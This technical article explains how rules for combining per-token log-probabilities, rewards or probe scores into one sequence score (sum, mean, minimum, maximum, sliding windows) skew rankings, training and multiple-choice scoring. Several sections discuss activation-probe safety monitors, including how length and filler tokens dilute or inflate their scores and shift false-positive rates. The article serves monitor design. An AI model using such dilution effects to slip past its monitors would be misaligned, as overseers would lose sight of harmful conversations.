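# How combining per-token scores into one sequence score distorts alignment measurements

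## Per-token scores and the rules for combining them

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and most of the numbers researchers can extract from it are scores for single tokens. Researchers usually want a score for something longer, such as an answer or a whole conversation, so they apply an aggregation rule, a function that combines the per-token scores into a single sequence score. The common rules are the sum, mean, minimum, maximum and weighted averages.

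Alignment research, which studies whether AI systems act as their developers and users intend, often relies on sequence scores. These scores determine which option counts as the model's answer on a multiple-choice test, how confident a model appears to be, which of two responses training makes more likely, and which conversations a safety monitor flags. In any of these cases, two rules for combining per-token scores can give opposite results for the same text and model.

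### Tokens and log-probabilities

A token is often a word, but it can also be a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of available tokens, before they train the model. Many use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words split into several. A text's length in tokens therefore depends on the vocabulary as well as the text.

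At each position the model outputs a raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The log-probability of the token that actually comes next is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a token with probability one, about -0.7 for one half and about -4.6 for one in a hundred.

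The chain rule of probability connects these numbers to the whole text. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, let $y_{<t}$ stand for the tokens before position $t$, and let $p_t=P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ be the probability of token $t$ given everything before it. Then

$$P(y\mid x)=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T, \qquad \log P(y\mid x)=\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_T.$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example of a model that predicts each word from only the preceding word. For the sentence "I want English food", the probabilities are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, and their product is 0.000031. Their logarithms add up to about -10.4. Software adds logarithms because a product of many small factors soon becomes too small for a computer to represent.

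A modern model needs only one pass to produce the sum. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop a popular evaluation library, describe the steps in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The library joins the prompt and response, drops the final token, and runs the rest through the model. It then takes the log-probabilities at the positions that predict the response and adds up those of the response's actual tokens. The prompt affects each of these scores, but its own tokens are not scored. The tokens whose scores are added form the scored span.

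Including the end-of-text marker in the span changes what the score measures. In the example above, the factor 0.68 is the probability that the sentence stops after "food". Jurafsky and Martin explain that without such a marker, the probabilities of all sentences of a given length add up to one, when the total across sentences of all lengths should be one. A sum that leaves the marker out gives the probability that a text begins with these tokens.

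Strictly, the sum of per-token log-probabilities is the log-probability of one way of splitting the text into tokens. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78 ways of encoding the short string "Hello, world", with nearly all the probability on the standard one. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that string probabilities can total less than one when only standard encodings are scored. The practical error is usually small. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues estimated the full probability by sampling other encodings. They found that the log-likelihood gap was at most 0.5% in most cases, but larger for text full of long, complex words.

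### Rewards and probe outputs

Per-token scores can be rewards as well as log-probabilities. A reward is a number that a trained model assigns to a token for how much the token adds to the quality of the response. The implicit reward used in preference optimization is instead computed from log-probabilities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, train a reward model with outputs between 0 and 1 until the sequence scores computed from its token rewards reproduce a given ranking of texts. The aggregation rule is part of that training, so a different rule produces different token rewards.

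A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the vectors the model computes internally at each token. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector $a_t$ at token $t$ by learned weights $\theta$ to get a score $\theta^{\top}a_t$. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to find conversations that could lead to serious harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find requests for help with cyberattacks.

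The sign of the scores determines how an extra token can change their sum. Log-probabilities never exceed zero, so an extra token can only lower their sum. An extra token can only raise a sum of rewards between 0 and 1. Linear probe scores can be positive or negative, so an extra token can raise or lower their sum.

### The rules

In the table, $s_1,\dots,s_T$ are the scores in the scored span and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$.

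| Rule | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t s_t$ | How probable is this exact text? (For rewards: how much reward in total?) |
| Product of probabilities | $\prod_t p_t=\exp\left(\sum_t \log p_t\right)$ | The same, on the probability scale |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | How predictable is a typical token? |
| Character or byte normalization | $\frac{1}{B}\sum_t s_t$, with $B$ the length in characters or bytes | How predictable is a typical stretch of text, whatever the vocabulary? |
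| Minimum | $\min_t s_t$ | How bad is the worst token? |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | How strong is the signal at its strongest token? |
| Last value | $s_T$ | What is the score once the model has read everything? |
| Softmax-weighted average | $\sum_t w_t s_t$, with $w_t=e^{s_t/\phi}\big/\sum_j e^{s_j/\phi}$ | What is the typical score, counting high scores more? |
| Maximum over sliding windows | $\max_i \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=i}^{i+k-1}s_t$ | How strong is the strongest passage of $k$ tokens? |

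The rules can produce widely different scores. In this invented example, a model gives the following log-probabilities to three responses to one prompt.

| Response | Token log-probabilities | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | four at -0.5 | -2.0 | -0.50 | -0.5 |
| B | nine at -0.1, one at -2.0 | -2.9 | -0.29 | -2.0 |
| C | two at -0.8 | -1.6 | -0.80 | -0.8 |

C wins under the sum, B under the mean and A under the minimum, and each result is correct for what its rule measures. C is the most probable text, with a probability of 0.20 against 0.14 for A and 0.06 for B. B's tokens are the most predictable on average, and A's least likely token is more probable than the least likely token in B or C. If B's least likely token is the dose in medical advice, the minimum is the right score to use, but if it is only an unusual adjective, using the minimum would reject a good answer.

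The exponential of the mean log-probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $(\prod_t p_t)^{1/T}$, and its inverse is perplexity, for which lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a toy language of three equally likely colour words, where perplexity is 3 for any test text because the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among three equal options. A second model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue". Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out in *MARS* that the geometric mean looks like a probability but is not one. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that it does not sum to one over all possible texts, so Response B's geometric mean of 0.75 does not mean that anything has a 75% chance of happening.

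Some researchers average the probabilities themselves, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) lists this score beside the geometric mean and warns that it can be overconfident. For B it gives 0.83. The gap between the two means can be much wider. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) scores a response by its least confident pair of adjacent words in order to detect hallucinations, which are statements the model made up. Replacing the arithmetic mean within each pair by the geometric mean cut the AUROC on one dataset, RAGTruth, by about 20 points. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one; 50 points is chance.) When one word in a pair has a probability near zero, the arithmetic mean is still about half the other word's probability, while the geometric mean is near zero. A description of a method that averages token scores is therefore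 incomplete unless it specifies which mean was used.

Dividing by characters or bytes removes the vocabulary from the denominator. The two lengths agree for plain English, but most Chinese characters take three bytes each. Biderman and colleagues offer byte normalization for answer choices and a related measure for whole datasets, bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB}=-\frac{1}{B\ln 2}\sum_t \log p_t.$$

This helps in comparing models with different vocabularies, because their perplexities are not comparable. Other rules compromise between the sum and the mean. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) tests the sum, the mean, and one such compromise, a penalty from machine translation that grows more slowly than length.

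The choice of denominator sometimes makes little difference. *SimCT* (2026) trains one model to imitate another with a different vocabulary, so it must score stretches of text that the two models split into different tokens. With one pair of models, the average benchmark result was 32.0 without normalization, 32.2 when dividing by bytes and 32.8 when dividing by tokens.

### Unequal weights, extremes and windows

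The sum and the mean weight every token equally, which is hard to justify when one token contains the answer. Bakman and colleagues give the example of asking which planet is known as the Red Planet. In the reply "Mars is known as the Red Planet", only "Mars" answers the question. They raise each token's probability to the power $w_t=\frac{1}{2T}+\frac{u_t}{2}$ and multiply the results, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $u_t$ is the token's importance. The importance comes from a second model, which judges how much worse the answer becomes when a phrase is missing. The importances sum to one, so the weights do too, and the logarithm of the result is a weighted average of log-probabilities.

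A probe can compute each token's weight from the token's score or activation. In the softmax-weighted average, a lower temperature $\phi$ gives high scores more weight, so the result approaches the maximum as $\phi$ nears zero and the plain mean as $\phi$ grows large. An attention probe learns a second vector $\theta_q$ and computes each token's weight from $\theta_q^{\top}a_t$, so a token can have a large weight without a high score. McKenzie and colleagues tested both methods.

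The "soft maximum" of Yang and colleagues differs from a softmax-weighted average, despite the similar name. Apart from a scaling factor, it is $\beta\log\sum_t e^{r_t/\beta}$, where $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$ and $\beta$ is a temperature. For $T$ equal rewards $r$, this expression equals $r+\beta\log T$, so it still rises slowly with length, while the softmax-weighted average stays at $r$.

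*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) proves that, as texts get longer, a weighted sum of per-token scores with non-negative weights cannot both maintain its response to a single informative token and stay bounded when every token carries the same small offset.

The minimum and the maximum each set the sequence score to a single token's score, with no weighting. The minimum picks out the most doubtful token when the scores are log-probabilities, and the maximum picks out the most dangerous token when they are probe scores where higher means more dangerous. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, generalize the minimum by taking a chosen quantile of the token log-probabilities, with the minimum at quantile 0.

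A sliding window is a compromise between using one token and using all of them. McKenzie and colleagues average over 40 neighbouring tokens and keep the highest average. Kramár and colleagues use windows of 10 tokens and apply attention weights within each. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence in long chains of reasoning by the lowest average over windows of about 2,000 tokens.

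The rationale for using only the last value is that the model processes text from left to right, so its activation at the final token can reflect everything before it. McKenzie and colleagues found that the last-token probe did consistently poorly. But *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which combines activation vectors before classifying company-related text, found the last token best for environmental content and the maximum best for social and governance content.

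### Ranking, weighting and thresholds

The use of a sequence score determines what counts as an error in it. When researchers rank candidates, they compare several responses to one prompt and keep the highest, so only the order matters. The sum and the product always give the same winner, as do the mean log-probability and (inverted) perplexity, and adding the same constant to every candidate's score changes nothing. The sum and the mean also give the same winner if all candidates have equally many tokens, but they can give different winners if the lengths differ. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tests grammar by comparing singular and plural verb forms, some of which split into two tokens. After the early stages of training, two-token singular forms always had a higher mean log-probability than their one-token plurals, a sign that the normalization was too strong.

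Training also depends on the size of the score. If the loss uses summed log-probabilities, response B contributes ten terms and response C two. With means, both responses have the same total weight, so each token in C counts five times as much as each token in B. A rule could therefore rank every pair of responses correctly and still let the wrong examples dominate training. *TAB-PO* (2026) describes this problem in models that extract structured records from text. Without normalization, examples with many records contribute more to the update because they are long, however difficult their decisions are.

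Comparing scores with a fixed threshold is the most demanding use of them, because scores from different prompts have to share one scale. In the cascades that Gupta and colleagues study, a small model answers first and passes the input to a larger one if its sequence score falls below a cutoff. Summing the per-token scores tends to send inputs with long outputs to the larger model regardless of quality, and averaging them can reverse this bias. In the invented example, a cutoff of -2.5 on the sum sends only B onward and a cutoff of -0.6 on the mean sends only C. Adding a constant to every score can also change the decision, even though it would not change a ranking. Kramár and colleagues chose their probes' thresholds on short prompts and found that attention probes flagged too many harmless long ones.

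One way around this is to set a separate cutoff for each prompt. Fu and colleagues generate 16 complete solutions to a problem, compute the confidence of each, and derive a cutoff from those values. They then stop any later solution to the same problem once its window confidence drops below the cutoff. A safety monitor has no set of comparable texts for each incoming conversation, so it has to use one threshold for all conversations.

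## How each rule responds to length, filler and extreme tokens

A monitor with one threshold for all conversations needs scores that do not drift with length. We can start to see which rules meet that condition by assuming that every token score in a text is an independent draw from one distribution, with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Real token scores are not independent, but most of the distortions appear even in this simplified case.

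### The sum and the mean

For a text of $L$ independent tokens, the sum $S_L$ and the mean $S_L/L$ have these expected values and variances:

$$E[S_L]=Lm,\quad \mathrm{Var}(S_L)=Lv,\qquad E\left[\frac{S_L}{L}\right]=m,\quad \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{S_L}{L}\right)=\frac{v}{L}.$$

The expected sum grows in proportion to length, so length can outweigh quality. In the earlier example, response C ranked first under the sum because it had only two tokens, even though they were the least predictable on average.

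In a collection of texts with different lengths, the variance of the sums has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=E[L]\,v+m^2\,\mathrm{Var}(L).$$

Suppose that $m=-1$ and $v=1$ for every text, and that lengths average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 30. The first part of the variance is then 100, and the second part, which comes from length, is 900. Length accounts for 90% of the variance in the sums, although no text is better than any other.

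Protein models treat a chain of amino acids much as a language model treats a sentence. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) reports that the summed log-likelihood fell by about 1.96 per unit of length across random protein families, and that length explained about 75% of its variance. Adding 1.96 times the length back to each score improved predictions for mutations that insert or delete amino acids.

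Researchers sometimes want a score that grows with length. Yang and colleagues, who train token rewards between 0 and 1, note that a sum suits a robot whose task is to stay upright as long as possible. But summing positive rewards also ranks longer summaries higher, even though length doesn't make a summary better.

The mean has the same expected value at every length, but it varies more among short texts. With $m=-1$ and $v=1$, its standard deviation is about 0.32 for 10-token texts and 0.10 for 100-token texts. If the means are roughly normally distributed, about 17% of 10-token texts score above -0.7 and another 17% score below -1.3, compared with about 0.1% in each direction for 100-token texts. If a collection has equal numbers of both lengths, more than 99% of the texts beyond either cutoff are 10-token texts.

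*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes the same effect in school rankings. Among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with fifth-grade reading scores, the 50 smallest included six of the best 50 and nine of the worst 50, where one or two of each would be expected. School size had almost no relation to the average score, but advocates who looked only at the top of the list concluded that small schools teach better. A researcher who keeps the responses with the highest mean log-probability can make the same mistake about short responses.

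These problems come from comparing texts of different lengths. When two texts are equally long, the sum and the mean do equally well, and a real difference is easier to detect with more tokens. If the underlying averages differ by 0.1 and $v=1$, the better text gets the higher score about 62% of the time at 20 tokens, 84% at 200 and almost always at 2,000.

### The minimum and the maximum

Every additional token is another chance for an extreme score. If a single token crosses a threshold with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $L$ independent tokens crosses it is

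$$P(\text{at least one crossing})=1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p=0.0001$, this chance is about 3% at 300 tokens, 26% at 3,000 and 95% at 30,000. When $pL$ is small, the chance is close to $pL$, so doubling the length roughly doubles the share of harmless texts that a monitor flags. Keeping that share at 1% for 3,000-token texts would require a threshold that only about one harmless token in 300,000 crosses.

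The extreme score itself moves much more slowly than the chance of crossing a fixed threshold. How slowly depends on the tail of the distribution. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the negative log-probability of each next token in web text. They found many values close to zero and a nearly exponential tail of large ones. If the whole distribution were exponential with average $b$, the expected minimum log-probability would be

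$$E\left[\min_t s_t\right]=-b\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1L\right)\approx -b(\ln L+0.58).$$

For $b=1$, the expected minimum is -2.9 at 10 tokens, -5.2 at 100 and -7.5 at 1,000. Each tenfold increase in length lowers it by about 2.3. With this kind of tail, lowering the threshold by $2.3b$ would offset the increase from 300 to 3,000 tokens. Without that change, the crossing rate in the example rises from 3% to 26%.

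Unlike a plain minimum, a fixed quantile, such as the tenth percentile of the token scores, settles at a constant value as the text gets longer, because the number of tokens below it grows with the text. This is a reason to prefer the quantile scores of Gupta and colleagues when lengths vary widely.

### Filler and single bad tokens

Texts also differ in how many of their tokens carry information about the property that a researcher wants to measure. Let a text have $k$ informative tokens with average score $a$, and add $n$ filler tokens with average score $f$. The new mean is

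$$\frac{ka+nf}{k+n}=f+\frac{k}{k+n}(a-f).$$

By the dilution formula, adding $n$ filler tokens to $k$ informative tokens moves the mean toward the filler's score, reducing the distance between them to $k/(k+n)$ of its original value.

Suppose a response has ten tokens with an average log-probability of -1.0, and stock phrases add ten filler tokens at -0.1 each. The sum falls from -10 to -11, which makes the response look slightly worse, while the mean rises from -1.0 to -0.55, which makes it look much better. The minimum does not change, because at least one of the original tokens scores -1.0 or lower.

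Filler can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second response has ten informative tokens that average -2.0. Its mean is below the first response's -1.0, but adding twelve filler tokens at -0.1 to the second response alone raises its mean to -0.96, so it now scores higher. If both responses receive the same filler, their order stays the same and the gap between their means shrinks. The smaller gap doesn't affect a ranking, but it can matter when a training loss depends on the size of the gap.

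*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists the token log-probabilities of several reasoning steps, which show dilution in real text. The eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered" has a mean log-probability of -2.15. A 67-token step that opens with the same two words has a mean of -0.41. Both start with low-probability tokens, as reasoning steps often do, but the longer step has many more high-probability tokens to average them with. The sums are about -17 and -27, so the short step ranks higher under the sum, while the long one ranks higher under the mean.

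Filler tokens dilute a softmax-weighted average more slowly than a plain mean, but they still dilute it. For example, if a probe gives one token a score of 5 and every filler token a score of 0, the weighted average at temperature 1 is 3.0 with 100 filler tokens and 0.65 with 1,000. The plain mean falls from 0.05 to 0.005, while the maximum stays at 5. At a lower temperature, it takes a longer text to dilute the weighted average by the same amount, but the score becomes more sensitive to any single token, as the maximum is.

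Changing a single token shows that sensitivity. If every token in a 100-token text has a log-probability of -0.3, replacing one with a token of probability 1 in 10,000 (log-probability -9.2) lowers the sum from -30 to -38.9, the mean from -0.30 to -0.39 and the minimum from -0.3 to -9.2. In a 1,000-token text, the same replacement lowers the mean by less than 0.01. One token can dominate a sum of log-probabilities because they have no lower limit, whereas a token's reward between 0 and 1 can change a sum by at most 1.

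The small effect on the mean can be a strength or a weakness, depending on what the rare token is. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) compares normalized and unnormalized uncertainty scores in translation and speech recognition. Normalization consistently helped, except in one case where leaving it out gave a large improvement. This was probably because longer translations had more chances to contain a token that the system failed to copy correctly, and averaging over the whole sentence masked the strong warning signal from that token.

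### Later tokens are easier to predict

The claim that the mean does not drift with length assumes that every position has the same expected score. Log-probabilities violate this assumption because the model has more context at later positions. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, averaged the log-probabilities of generated responses at each position and found that the average rose by about 0.15 per 10 tokens after position 20. It also rose within sentences, by about 0.08 per 5 tokens after the last punctuation mark. Despite having little context, the first few tokens had high probabilities because many responses open with stock phrases.

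A trend of this size is enough to determine which response scores higher. Suppose the expected log-probability is -1.0 for the first 20 tokens and then rises by 0.015 per token. A 20-token response has an expected mean of -1.0 and a 60-token response has an expected mean of about -0.80, although neither is better at any given position. The rise must end before position 90, because log-probabilities cannot exceed zero.

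Shi and colleagues correct for position by multiplying each token's probability by two factors, which shrink the later the token appears in the response and in its sentence. With their default settings, the response factor removes only 0.01 per 10 tokens, a fifteenth of the trend they measured. The two factors together raised the accuracy of the selected answers from 61.0% to 62.4%.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found the same trend in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens. It usually fell as Llama models generated more text. They swapped the text that the model had to continue and traced most of the decline to the model's conditioning on its own output, whatever the task. Unexpected context raised the branching factor again. Training for helpfulness and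 safety lowered the starting level, in some cases from about 12 to 1.2, so a position correction that fits one model may be wrong for another.

Human-written text shows the same trend, but more slowly. Scheibner and colleagues found that web text kept getting more predictable out to about 10,000 characters of context, while poems seemed to reach a plateau. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) extended the measurement to much longer documents, using 500 books and 500 scientific documents. They gave four models varying amounts of preceding text and scored the next 32 tokens. Over twelve doublings of the context, each doubling made the tokens easier to predict but helped less than the one before, with no sign of a plateau. In computer code and formal proofs, the gains followed a different curve.

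These effects are systematic but small. Lufkin and colleagues note that the spread between documents, and between passages within them, is many times the effect of context on any one passage. The position trend is therefore unlikely to decide a comparison between two different documents of similar length. It matters more when comparing nearly equal candidates of different lengths, or when averaging over thousands of texts, because the random differences cancel and the trend remains.

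### When dividing by length removes the bias

Dividing by length gives the same expected score at every length only if the expected total is proportional to length. Suppose instead that the expected total is a straight line with an intercept, $E[S_L]=c+bL$. Then

$$\frac{E[S_L]}{L}=b+\frac{c}{L}.$$

With $c=-4$ and $b=-0.4$, the expected mean is -0.80 at 10 tokens, -0.44 at 100 and -0.404 at 1,000. An intercept like $c$ can come from an opening that is unusually hard or easy to predict, or from the end-of-text marker, which adds one score to every text regardless of length.

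Biologists face the same problem when they divide an organ's weight by body weight. Oestereicher, da Silva-Buttkus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking ratio-based normalization towards model-based approaches in heart weight analysis*, simulated two groups in which a second measurement equals 30 plus 1.5 times the first, plus noise. The first measurement averages 35 in one group and 30 in the other. Dividing the expected second measurement by the average first measurement gives ratios of 2.36 and 2.50, which differ even though both groups follow the same line. Ratios agreed with the fitted models only when the line passed through the origin.

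For language, the expected total loss (the negative of the summed log-probability) grows nonlinearly with length. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) gives it as $Lh+E_L$ for an ideally trained model, where $h$ is the long-run loss per token and $E_L$ is the information that the first $L$ tokens carry about what follows. The mean loss is therefore $h+E_L/L$. If $E_L$ levelled off, $E_L/L$ would shrink to a tenth whenever the length grew tenfold.

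The measurements of Lufkin and colleagues imply a much slower decline. In their model of the data, the expected loss at position $t$ is $h+Kt^{-\eta}$, where $K$ is a constant and $\eta$ is between about 0.27 and 0.38 for books and scientific documents. Adding this up over a long text and dividing by its length gives

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(h+Kt^{-\eta}\right)\approx h+\frac{K}{1-\eta}L^{-\eta}.$$

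Making a text ten times longer now removes only about half of the extra term. The mean depends on length much less than the sum does, but length still affects it in texts of thousands of tokens.

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that for outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty from the summed log-probability rose with length, while perplexity, which uses the mean, fell. In translation, quality had almost no relation to length, so both trends were length bias. But in a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell as answers got longer, so part of the rise in the summed uncertainty reflected real errors.

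To correct for length, they fit a straight line of uncertainty against length and keep each score's difference from the line. Unlike dividing by length, this allows for an intercept. Where quality itself depends on length, they fit a second line for quality and add that part of the trend back. The protein correction of 1.96 per unit of length works in a similar way.

Subtracting the expected score does not make the random variation equal. In the simplified case, $S_L-Lm$ has an average of zero at every length but a variance of $Lv$, so long texts now fill both ends of the ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation as well removes both effects:

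$$z=\frac{S_L-Lm}{\sqrt{Lv}}.$$

For real text, neither the expected sum nor its standard deviation follows the simple formulas, so both have to be estimated from reference texts of similar length.

### Correlation between neighbouring tokens

One reason is that neighbouring scores tend to rise and fall together, for example when a passage is technical or quotes another text. Positive correlation makes the sum and the mean more variable than the formulas for independent tokens suggest. If the correlation between scores $j$ positions apart is $\rho^j$, the variance of the mean in a long text is approximately

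$$\frac{v}{L}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the variance triples, and 300 tokens give no more precision than 100 independent ones.

Correlation between tokens usually slows the decline in random variation as text grows, but doesn't stop it. Yang, Li and Holtzman build on a theorem about text that a model generates itself. It shows that the average gap between a token's negative log-probability and the entropy at its position approaches zero as the text grows, because the gap's expected value is zero whatever came before. The theorem doesn't require tokens to be independent or to have the same distribution at every position. In the paper's measurements, the spread of the mean log-probability dropped sharply within the first ten tokens.

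As a result, long responses of equal length from the same model and prompt tend to have similar mean log-probabilities, even when their content differs. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this tendency. Because the means are so close, a small length effect can decide how the responses rank.

Correlation between token scores raises the variance of the mean, but it makes threshold errors rarer than the independent formula predicts. If crossings come in runs of $c$ tokens on average, there are fewer separate occasions for one, and the chance of at least one crossing in a text is roughly $1-(1-p)^{L/c}$. With $p=0.0001$, 3,000 tokens and runs of five, this chance is about 6% instead of 26%. The expected number of crossing tokens is still 0.3 per text, but they fall in fewer texts.

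Differences between topics also concentrate the errors. Suppose a tenth of harmless conversations are about chemistry and each of their tokens has a 0.001 probability of crossing the threshold, while tokens in other conversations never cross it. The average is still 0.0001 per token. At 3,000 tokens, the monitor flags 95% of the chemistry conversations and none of the others, or 9.5% overall. The overall rate is lower than the 26% for independent tokens, but the monitor is useless for harmless chemistry conversations.

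The chance of a crossing cannot exceed $pL$, which is 30% here, whatever form the dependence takes. Published statistics on text are a poor guide to how far below that limit a monitor will fall, because they describe characters rather than the scores a probe assigns to them. Scheibner and colleagues found strong dependence between characters up to 5 to 10 positions apart, which is one or two tokens, and weak dependence over thousands. The length of the runs has to come from the monitor's own scores on harmless text.

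A sliding window produces runs of similar averages even when the token scores have no runs, because neighbouring windows overlap. A 3,000-token text has 2,961 windows of 40 tokens, but each shares 39 tokens with the next, and only 75 fit without overlapping. The highest window average still tends to rise with text length. Window averages vary less than single-token scores, so a threshold closer to the typical score can give the same error rate.

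### The same text in more tokens

Changing the tokenizer's vocabulary changes $L$ even when the text stays the same. In Scheibner and colleagues' data, a token covers four to five characters on average, depending on the model and the texts.

Suppose one model encodes a word as a single token with log-probability -3.0, while another splits it into two tokens at -2.9 and -0.1, because the first token almost determines the second. The sum is -3.0 either way, but the mean rises from -3.0 to -1.5 and the minimum rises slightly, from -3.0 to -2.9. A split that preserves the sum can never lower the minimum, because neither token can be less probable than the whole word. Predictable second tokens may also explain why, in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, two-token verb forms had higher means than their one-token counterparts.

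A model's vocabulary can change whether a response passes a cutoff on mean log-probability per token. A 1,200-character response has 250 tokens under a vocabulary that averages 4.8 characters per token, and 300 under one that averages 4.0. If two models with these vocabularies both give the response a total log-probability of -250, its mean is -1.0 under the first and -0.83 under the second. A cutoff of -0.9 would reject the response under the first model and accept it under the second. Dividing the total by characters or bytes gives the same score for both models.

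The assumption of equal totals applies to two models that each use their standard encoding. Feeding one model an unusual encoding also changes the sum. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, Chirkova and colleagues found that in 90% of word-like blocks, the standard encoding had more than 99.9% of the probability. Any other encoding of such a block therefore has a log-probability at least 6.9 lower.

Comparing models therefore requires scoring the same raw text under each model's own standard encoding. Lufkin and colleagues measure context in bytes and start every scored passage at a byte where a token begins in every vocabulary they use.

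The sum of probe scores can change with the tokenizer, because no chain rule keeps it constant. A tokenizer that splits text into smaller tokens gives the probe more positions to score, so the maximum has more chances to cross the threshold, and a 40-token window covers less text.

The table gives the direction of each effect. "More length" means more tokens of the same kind. Filler means tokens with log-probabilities near zero, small positive rewards or low probe scores. The extreme token replaces an ordinary one and has a very low log-probability, a reward near zero or a very high probe score. The column on finer tokenization applies when the total log-probability stays the same.

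| Rule | More length | Easy filler | One extreme token | Finer tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | Falls in proportion to length | Falls slightly | Falls by the full difference | No change |
| Sum of positive rewards | Rises in proportion to length | Rises | Falls by at most 1 if rewards are between 0 and 1 | Usually rises |
| Mean log-probability | No drift if tokens are independent; rises if later tokens are easier | Rises | Falls by $1/L$ of the difference | Rises |
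| Log-probability per byte | Same as the mean | Rises | Falls slightly | No change |
| Minimum log-probability | Falls slowly | No change | Falls to that token's score | Rises or stays the same |
| Maximum probe score | Rises slowly | No change | Rises to that token's score | Usually rises |
| Softmax-weighted average of probe scores | Rises at first, then levels off | Falls | Rises, by more than the mean | Can go either way |
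| Highest average over windows of $k$ tokens | Rises slowly | No change if it is outside the top window; falls if it breaks up the passage | Rises by up to $1/k$ of the difference | Can go either way |

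## Scoring answer choices by likelihood

The candidate answers to a multiple-choice question often differ in length, so the aggregation rule can determine which one counts as the model's answer. Researchers use likelihood scoring mainly on base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Biderman and colleagues point out that the method requires log-probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

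An evaluation program writes a prompt such as "Question: What causes the seasons on Earth? Answer:" and appends each candidate answer in turn, so no prompt contains more than one candidate. It reads the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens, combines them into one score and takes the highest-scoring candidate as the model's answer. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) call this the cloze formulation in *OLMES* and trace it to the developers of GPT-3, who got much better results this way than by asking the model for the letter of an answer.

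### The four scores

Four scores are common. Here $a$ is the answer, $q$ is the prompt with the question, and $u$ is a prompt without the question, such as just "Answer:".

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Raw sum | $\log P(a\mid q)$ |
| Per token | $\log P(a\mid q)$ divided by the number of tokens in $a$ |
| Per character or byte | $\log P(a\mid q)$ divided by the number of characters or bytes in $a$ |
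| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | $\log P(a\mid q)-\log P(a\mid u)$ |

The LM Evaluation Harness, the library that Biderman and colleagues develop, reports two accuracies for most multiple-choice tasks. Each is the share of questions on which the correct answer has the highest score. For `acc`, the score is the sum of the answer's token log-probabilities, and `acc_norm` divides that sum by the answer's length. Biderman and colleagues describe the length as bytes and Gu and colleagues describe it as characters, but the two counts are the same for plain English. Both metrics use the same log-probabilities, so reporting both requires no extra scoring, whereas PMI requires scoring each answer a second time, without the question.

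In this invented example, the choices are a short wrong answer and a long right one. The character counts include the space before the answer, as Gu and colleagues recommend.

| | "the weather" (wrong) | "the tilt of Earth's axis" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 | 6 |
| Characters | 12 | 25 |
| Raw sum | **-4.0** | -4.4 |
| Per token | -2.00 | **-0.73** |
| Per character | -0.33 | **-0.18** |
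| Log-probability without the question | -8.0 | -18.0 |
| PMI | 4.0 | **13.6** |

The raw sum selects the wrong answer and the other three scores select the right one, so the question counts as an error under `acc` and a success under `acc_norm`.

Dividing by length can also turn a correct answer into an error. Suppose the question is what keeps the planets in orbit, and "gravity" is a single token with a log-probability of -2.3. A wrong answer, "the pull of the Sun's magnetic field", has eight tokens that average -1.1, for a total of -8.8. The model assigns "gravity" about 665 times more probability, but the wrong answer scores higher both per token (-1.1 versus -2.3) and per character (-0.24 versus -0.29).

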